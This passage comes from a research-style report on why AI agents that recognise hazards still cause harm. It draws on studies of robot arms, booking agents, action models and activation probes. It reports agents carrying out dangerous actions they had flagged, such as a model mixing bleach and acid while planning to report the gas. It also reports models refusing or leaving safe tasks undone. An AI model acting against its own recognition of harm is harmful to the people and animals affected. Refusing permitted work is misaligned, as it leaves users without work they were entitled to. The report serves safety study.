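| Comparison | Test the agent with and without it before relying on it |

A memory of past failures needs a relevance cut-off and a limit on how much the agent reads. When Ji and colleagues replaced Sentry's matched lessons with random ones, its scores fell by an average of 29%. In the crash-report study, poor matches were associated with missed dangers. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen's success rate on ALFWorld was 96.0% when it retrieved up to five past runs, compared with 86.0% for one run and 91.3% for ten.

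The company has already fixed part of the problem, so part of the record should expire. The warning that the test credentials also give access to production is now false, but the advice to read the name still holds because the address could still be wrong. Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe an assistant that used an old postcode from its memory even though the email it was answering contained the correction.

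Deleting lessons according to their track record is riskier. AutoRefine, one of the systems Wang and colleagues compared, regularly removes the lessons that appear least often in successful runs. It beat a simpler store of lessons in only one of six comparisons, though the two systems also differed in other ways. The method could backfire for safety lessons, because a run in which the agent stops and asks may count as a failure. The system would then delete the lesson that had prevented an accident.

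Testing whether memory makes an agent worse requires comparing the agent with and without it, because violations can also accumulate over time for other reasons. Al-Tawaha and colleagues followed an assistant through one Enron mailbox from January 2000 to August 2001, as the company approached collapse and its emails grew more sensitive. Violations accumulated even for an assistant with no memory, so a developer who compared only the first month with the last would have wrongly attributed all of them to memory. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for memories that have gone wrong, repeats the same questions with the memory removed, and the rate of unsafe behaviour drops substantially.

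The company could run its own comparison by reusing the two copies of the project that test the cause of the accident. It would run its agent several times in each copy, with and without the record. The record is worth keeping if, with it, the agent destroys fewer customer orders in the copy that leads to production and still clears the database in the other.

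## Why can a model recognise a danger and still cause harm?

An agent can still delete the customer orders even if it has the right accident record in its input or learned the lesson in training. Avoiding the accident takes four steps, and a failure description helps only if it supplies a missing step.

| Step | In the invented database accident | What a failure description could add |
|---|---|---|
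| Notice the relevant feature | See that nothing so far confirms which database this is | A pointer to what to look at |
| Recognise the hazard | Work out that the deletion could destroy live orders | The link between the feature and the harm |
| Choose a safe action | Decide to read the name first, although the developer asked for a deletion | A better action and a reason to prefer it |
| Carry it out | Run the right command and act on the result | Little beyond the exact command |

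If each $p$ is the chance that a step succeeds once the earlier ones have, then

$$P(\text{harm avoided}) = p_{\text{notice}}\times p_{\text{recognise}}\times p_{\text{choose}}\times p_{\text{carry out}}$$

If the four probabilities were 0.5, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 (invented values), the agent would avoid the harm 34% of the time. Raising recognition from 0.9 to 1 would increase this to only 38%, whereas raising the chance of noticing the feature from 0.5 to 0.9 would increase it to 62%. The formula leaves out cases where an agent avoids harm by luck, for instance because it can't do the task. Post-mortems mostly cover the second step, explaining why something was dangerous, and many current models already do this well when asked.

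### Household hazards

In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had twelve vision-language models, which read images as well as text, control a simulated robot arm in household scenes. Ninety-one of the scenes contain a hazard. In one, the model is told to close a microwave while a cat is in the door's path. None of these tasks can be completed safely, so the model should decline. Another 12 scenes have similar instructions but no hazard, to reveal which models refuse everything or can't do the tasks.

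The test runs in a closed loop, in which the model issues up to three movements, sees new camera images and then decides what to do next. After every step, a program checks the simulator for harm, such as the door touching the cat. The simulator doesn't model heat or breakage, so for some hazards "harm" means only that the dangerous arrangement came about. In a separate test, the researchers showed each model the same scenes and instructions and asked only whether following the instructions would be risky.

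Ten of the twelve models called more than 87% of the hazardous instructions risky, but when the models controlled the arm, only two declined in more than 70% of episodes. Overall, the models declined in 27.3% of episodes, failed for other reasons in 35.3% and caused harm in 37.4%.

The agents wrote a short comment after each set of actions, and a language model used these comments to sort the harmful episodes into four classes. Three of the classes come from *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026), and the fourth, attention failure, is new. The classes correspond roughly to the steps above.

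| Class | What the agent's comments show | Missing step | Share of harmful episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention failure | No mention of the victim, or of the hazard as a hazard | Noticing | 48.7% |
| Perception failure | A mistake about either, such as calling a lit stove off | Noticing | 8.7% |
| Reasoning failure | A correct mention, but no sign of seeing a danger | Recognising | 26.2% |
| Alignment failure | Awareness of a danger, followed by the harmful action | Choosing or carrying out | 16.3% |

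The mix differed greatly between models.

| Model | Instructions it called risky | Episodes it declined | Episodes with harm | Attention failures, share of harm | Alignment failures, share of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% | 59.5% | 13.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 87.5% | 7.0% | 67.4% | 54.3% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5% | 8.4% | 69.6% | 51.1% | 6.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% | 16.9% | 67.6% |

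The first three models overlooked the hazard in 51% to 60% of their harmful episodes, although they called over 87% of the same instructions risky when asked. Part of this gap may come from how the researchers measured it, since an agent can notice a hazard without writing it down. The yes-or-no question also directed attention to risk, and the researchers asked it only about hazardous instructions, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%.

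Still, harm fell from 37.4% to 30.4% when the prompt included a reminder that the people, babies and animals in the images were living beings. Asking for brief reasoning before each action made almost no difference. The reminder contained no new facts about cats or microwaves, so it probably worked by making the agents look for victims.

Claude Fable 5.2 had the opposite pattern. It declined as often as any model in the test, and in two thirds of the episodes where it still caused harm, it showed awareness of a danger, though not always the relevant one. The published rates imply that 56 of its 71 harmful episodes involved poisoning, where the task was to put medicine or a cleaning product near food or within reach of a baby or a kitten. In one, it placed medicine next to a baby while "staying clear of the baby", which guards against a collision but not against poisoning. A report of a child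 poisoned by medicine left within reach would describe the danger it missed. Such a report would help GPT-6 Astra less in the microwave scene, where the model planned to keep the door clear of the cat but hit the cat anyway.

### When the agent has seen the danger

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models in eleven laboratory and kitchen tasks. The models flagged the hazard before acting in 73% of unsafe episodes, and in 55% of those where they controlled the robot in a closed loop. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that bleach and hydrochloric acid produce chlorine gas, poured one into the other, and planned to mention the gas in its report. The household results, by contrast, might suggest that agents mostly fail to look for hazards. Alt's classifier had access to full reasoning from some models, whereas Chang and colleagues had only short comments, which may explain part of the difference.

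Office work on a computer is closer to the database case. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks in which each screen is harmless and the danger appears only when the agent combines two of them. One task is to book a spa session for a client. Her record shows that she is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, and another page lists the hot tub at 40 °C. Agents opened the page with the decisive fact about the person in at least 99.3% of runs where the task led them to it.

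The researchers then showed models the pages from these tasks and asked whether to stop. Models that could reason at length said to stop for 90% to 97% of the harmful bookings and only 9% to 15% of matching safe ones. When they had to act, these models still carried out 18% to 51% of the harmful bookings. In more than four fifths of those cases, the same model had answered that the booking should stop.

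General advice to be careful reduced harmful bookings less than naming the hazard did. With reasoning on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made 50.0% of the harmful bookings by default, 28.3% when instructed to check the screen for anything unsafe, and 2.1% when the user named the hazard. A retrieved accident record falls somewhere between the last two conditions, because it describes a possible hazard but can't confirm that the hazard is present.

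Where the warning appears also matters. With reasoning off, the same model made the harmful booking in 58.3% of runs when the warning was in an email on the screen, 14.4% when the user's instruction quoted that warning, and 7.6% when the user gave the warning directly. An accident record might therefore work better in an agent's instructions than on a page it opens, though the researchers didn't test records of past accidents.

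The five proprietary configurations made at most 3.6% of the harmful bookings. Three of them also completed only 24% to 66% of the safe ones, so they avoided some of the harm by making fewer bookings of any kind.

### Robot models that cannot refuse

Some robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns an image and an instruction directly into arm movements and cannot object in words. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, gave two such models ordinary kitchen tasks with a reason attached, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick. They phrased each harmful reason in three ways, from implied to blunt, and wrote a harmless version for comparison.

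The model π0.5 completed the task in 97.1% of runs when given a harmless reason, and in 95.4%, 96.6% and 95.4% of runs as the harmful purpose became more explicit. The other model, OpenVLA-OFT, failed all 560 runs that included a reason, harmless or harmful, because it couldn't process the extra sentence. Its failures therefore don't show that it is safe.

Karne and Balaji also trained linear probes to tell harmful from harmless instructions by a model's activations. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful instruction above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. On the vision-language models from which the two robot models descend, the probes scored 0.99 or more. After robot training, the scores were lower:

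| Robot model | Drop for implied harm | Drop for harm stated as fact | Drop for blunt harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

Robot training seems to have made harmful intent harder for linear probes to detect, especially when the instruction only implied it. The information may still be present in a form that a linear probe can't find. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.97 to 1.00, so the probes may have been detecting vocabulary rather than intent. Both robot models were trained on one narrow set of tasks, so other robot training might have a different effect.

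Training a model on the tasks doesn't by itself make it safer. When Chang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on demonstrations without hazards, its completion rate in safe scenes rose from 19.4% to 38.9%, but the share of hazardous scenes in which it caused harm also rose, from 19.0% to 34.6%. An accident report might restore some of the model's lost ability to recognise danger, but it can't give a model that only outputs movements a way to refuse. A developer would have to train the model to stay still or put a separate check in front of it.

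### Harm that a model represents but does not act on

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) examines a gap between recognition and action in ordinary chat. Three open models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with a lot of web text, such as English and Japanese, but only 43.9% in languages with little web text, such as Swahili and Khmer. The models might have failed to recognise the harm in those languages, or recognised it and answered anyway.

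To find out which, the researchers averaged the models' activations over harmful requests ($\mu_H$) and harmless ones ($\mu_N$) in the well-resourced languages. The difference gives a direction, and a request's harmfulness score is how far its activations $h(x)$ point that way:

$$v = \frac{\mu_H-\mu_N}{\lVert \mu_H-\mu_N\rVert}, \qquad s(x) = h(x)\cdot v$$

The score still separated harmful from harmless requests in the other languages, but harmful requests scored lower than they did in English. In an invented example, a model refuses any request that scores above 5. English requests score about 8 if harmful and 2 if harmless, while Swahili requests score about 4 and −1. The scores still separate the harmful Swahili requests from the harmless ones, but the model refuses none of them because they all score below 5.

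Removing the direction from the activations nearly eliminated refusals in one model and cut them below 15% in the other two, so the direction helps cause refusals. The researchers then used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language to reset the cut-off. Their system strengthened the direction when it classed a request as harmful and removed it otherwise. In the six languages with the least web text, this raised refusals of harmful requests to 67.2%, with 12.7% of harmless requests refused.

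The remaining failures had different causes in Gemma and Qwen. In Gemma, 93.7% were requests that the classifier had mislabelled as harmless. In Qwen, 67.8% were requests that the classifier had correctly labelled as harmful, but the model answered them even with the direction strengthened. Better examples of harm could help Gemma, while Qwen needs a stronger connection between recognising harm and refusing.

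The connection between recognising a danger and acting on it may be hard to repair. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) found that a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous from benign medical cases with an AUROC of 0.982, while the model's written answers detected only 45.1% of the hazards. According to the paper's full title, mechanistic methods could not correct the errors.

### A quiz, a stated choice and an action

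These results limit what a test score can show. A quiz tests whether a model recognises that an action is dangerous, a stated choice is the option it picks when given several, and an observed action is what it does during a task. *SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three similar measures on 300 pairs of situations that differ in a single fact, such as whether a policy permits an upload. It measured how much that fact changed the response, in percentage points.

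| Model | Judging whether the action is safe | Choosing between the action and stopping | Choosing any next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 73.2 | 68.0 | 42.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.8 | 40.9 | 10.8 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 58.8 | 36.1 | 1.7 |

The effect shrank at each step in all six models tested. GLM-4.7-Flash still chose the unsafe action in 98.3% of cases when it was free to do anything. Even the last column only partly tests conduct, because the researchers recorded just the first action and never ran it.

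Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on five hazardous tasks. It refused every request made in text but none when it controlled a physical robot. In *SafetyALFRED*, Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave models full descriptions of kitchen scenes. The best model identified 92.5% of the hazards in a quiz but took the right corrective action for only 60.1% while also doing a household task.

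By this standard, the workplace accident questions that Zhu and colleagues used test knowledge, and the two-option tests of documents about AI behaviour measure stated choices. A further test would be needed to show that a higher score on either means fewer accidents.

The easier tests, which only ask an agent to explain a risk, are still useful for diagnosis. An agent that can't say why clearing an unidentified database is risky may learn from a post-mortem. But if it explains the risk correctly and still deletes the tables, another explanation is unlikely to help much. It may instead need a prompt at the right moment, practice in choosing to check first, or software that blocks the command.

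### Would training on the right failures close the gap?

The experiments show that models often don't apply their general knowledge of a hazard when they act. But nobody had trained these models on failure descriptions for the tested tasks, so the results don't show that such training fails, or what a model would do after studying a hundred accidents with microwaves and pets.

Some evidence supports the reply. In Alt's study, the rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% in closed-loop control, but the increase came entirely from the three open-weight models. The three closed models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, showed no measurable rise, so the gap isn't inevitable. Alt suggests that their safety training covers more work with tools, but this is a guess because the companies haven't published how they train. The two OpenAI models also left 20% and 28% of the harmless closed-loop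 tasks unfinished.

In *EMBGuard*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained small models to judge whether a proposed action is dangerous in a given scene. They derived seven kinds of risk from injury data and safety guidelines, then generated 15,100 pairs of an image and a proposed action. Some safe pairs closely resemble dangerous ones, with either the action or the scene changed. For example, watering a plant above a power strip is dangerous, but moving the strip is safe, and so is watering the plant once the strip is gone. They report that the trained models judge risk about as well as much larger proprietary ones, with far fewer false alarms.

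The trained model serves as a separate safety check, so the agent doesn't have to recall the lesson during the task. However, the agent or its software still has to act on the model's warnings.

The reply is most convincing when a model lacks a specific fact, as with the medicine near the baby. It is weaker when the model already gives the right answer if asked, because more training on that fact would help only if it changed when the model uses it. The agents in *SafeBranch* improved after training on the decision itself rather than on an account of the accident.

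To test directly whether accident descriptions change how a model acts, researchers could fine-tune one copy on accident records that cover the hazards in a benchmark, and another on equally long records of unrelated accidents. Both copies would then act in new scenes, with and without hazards. If the first copy caused less harm than the second and finished as many of the safe tasks, the descriptions would have changed how it acts.
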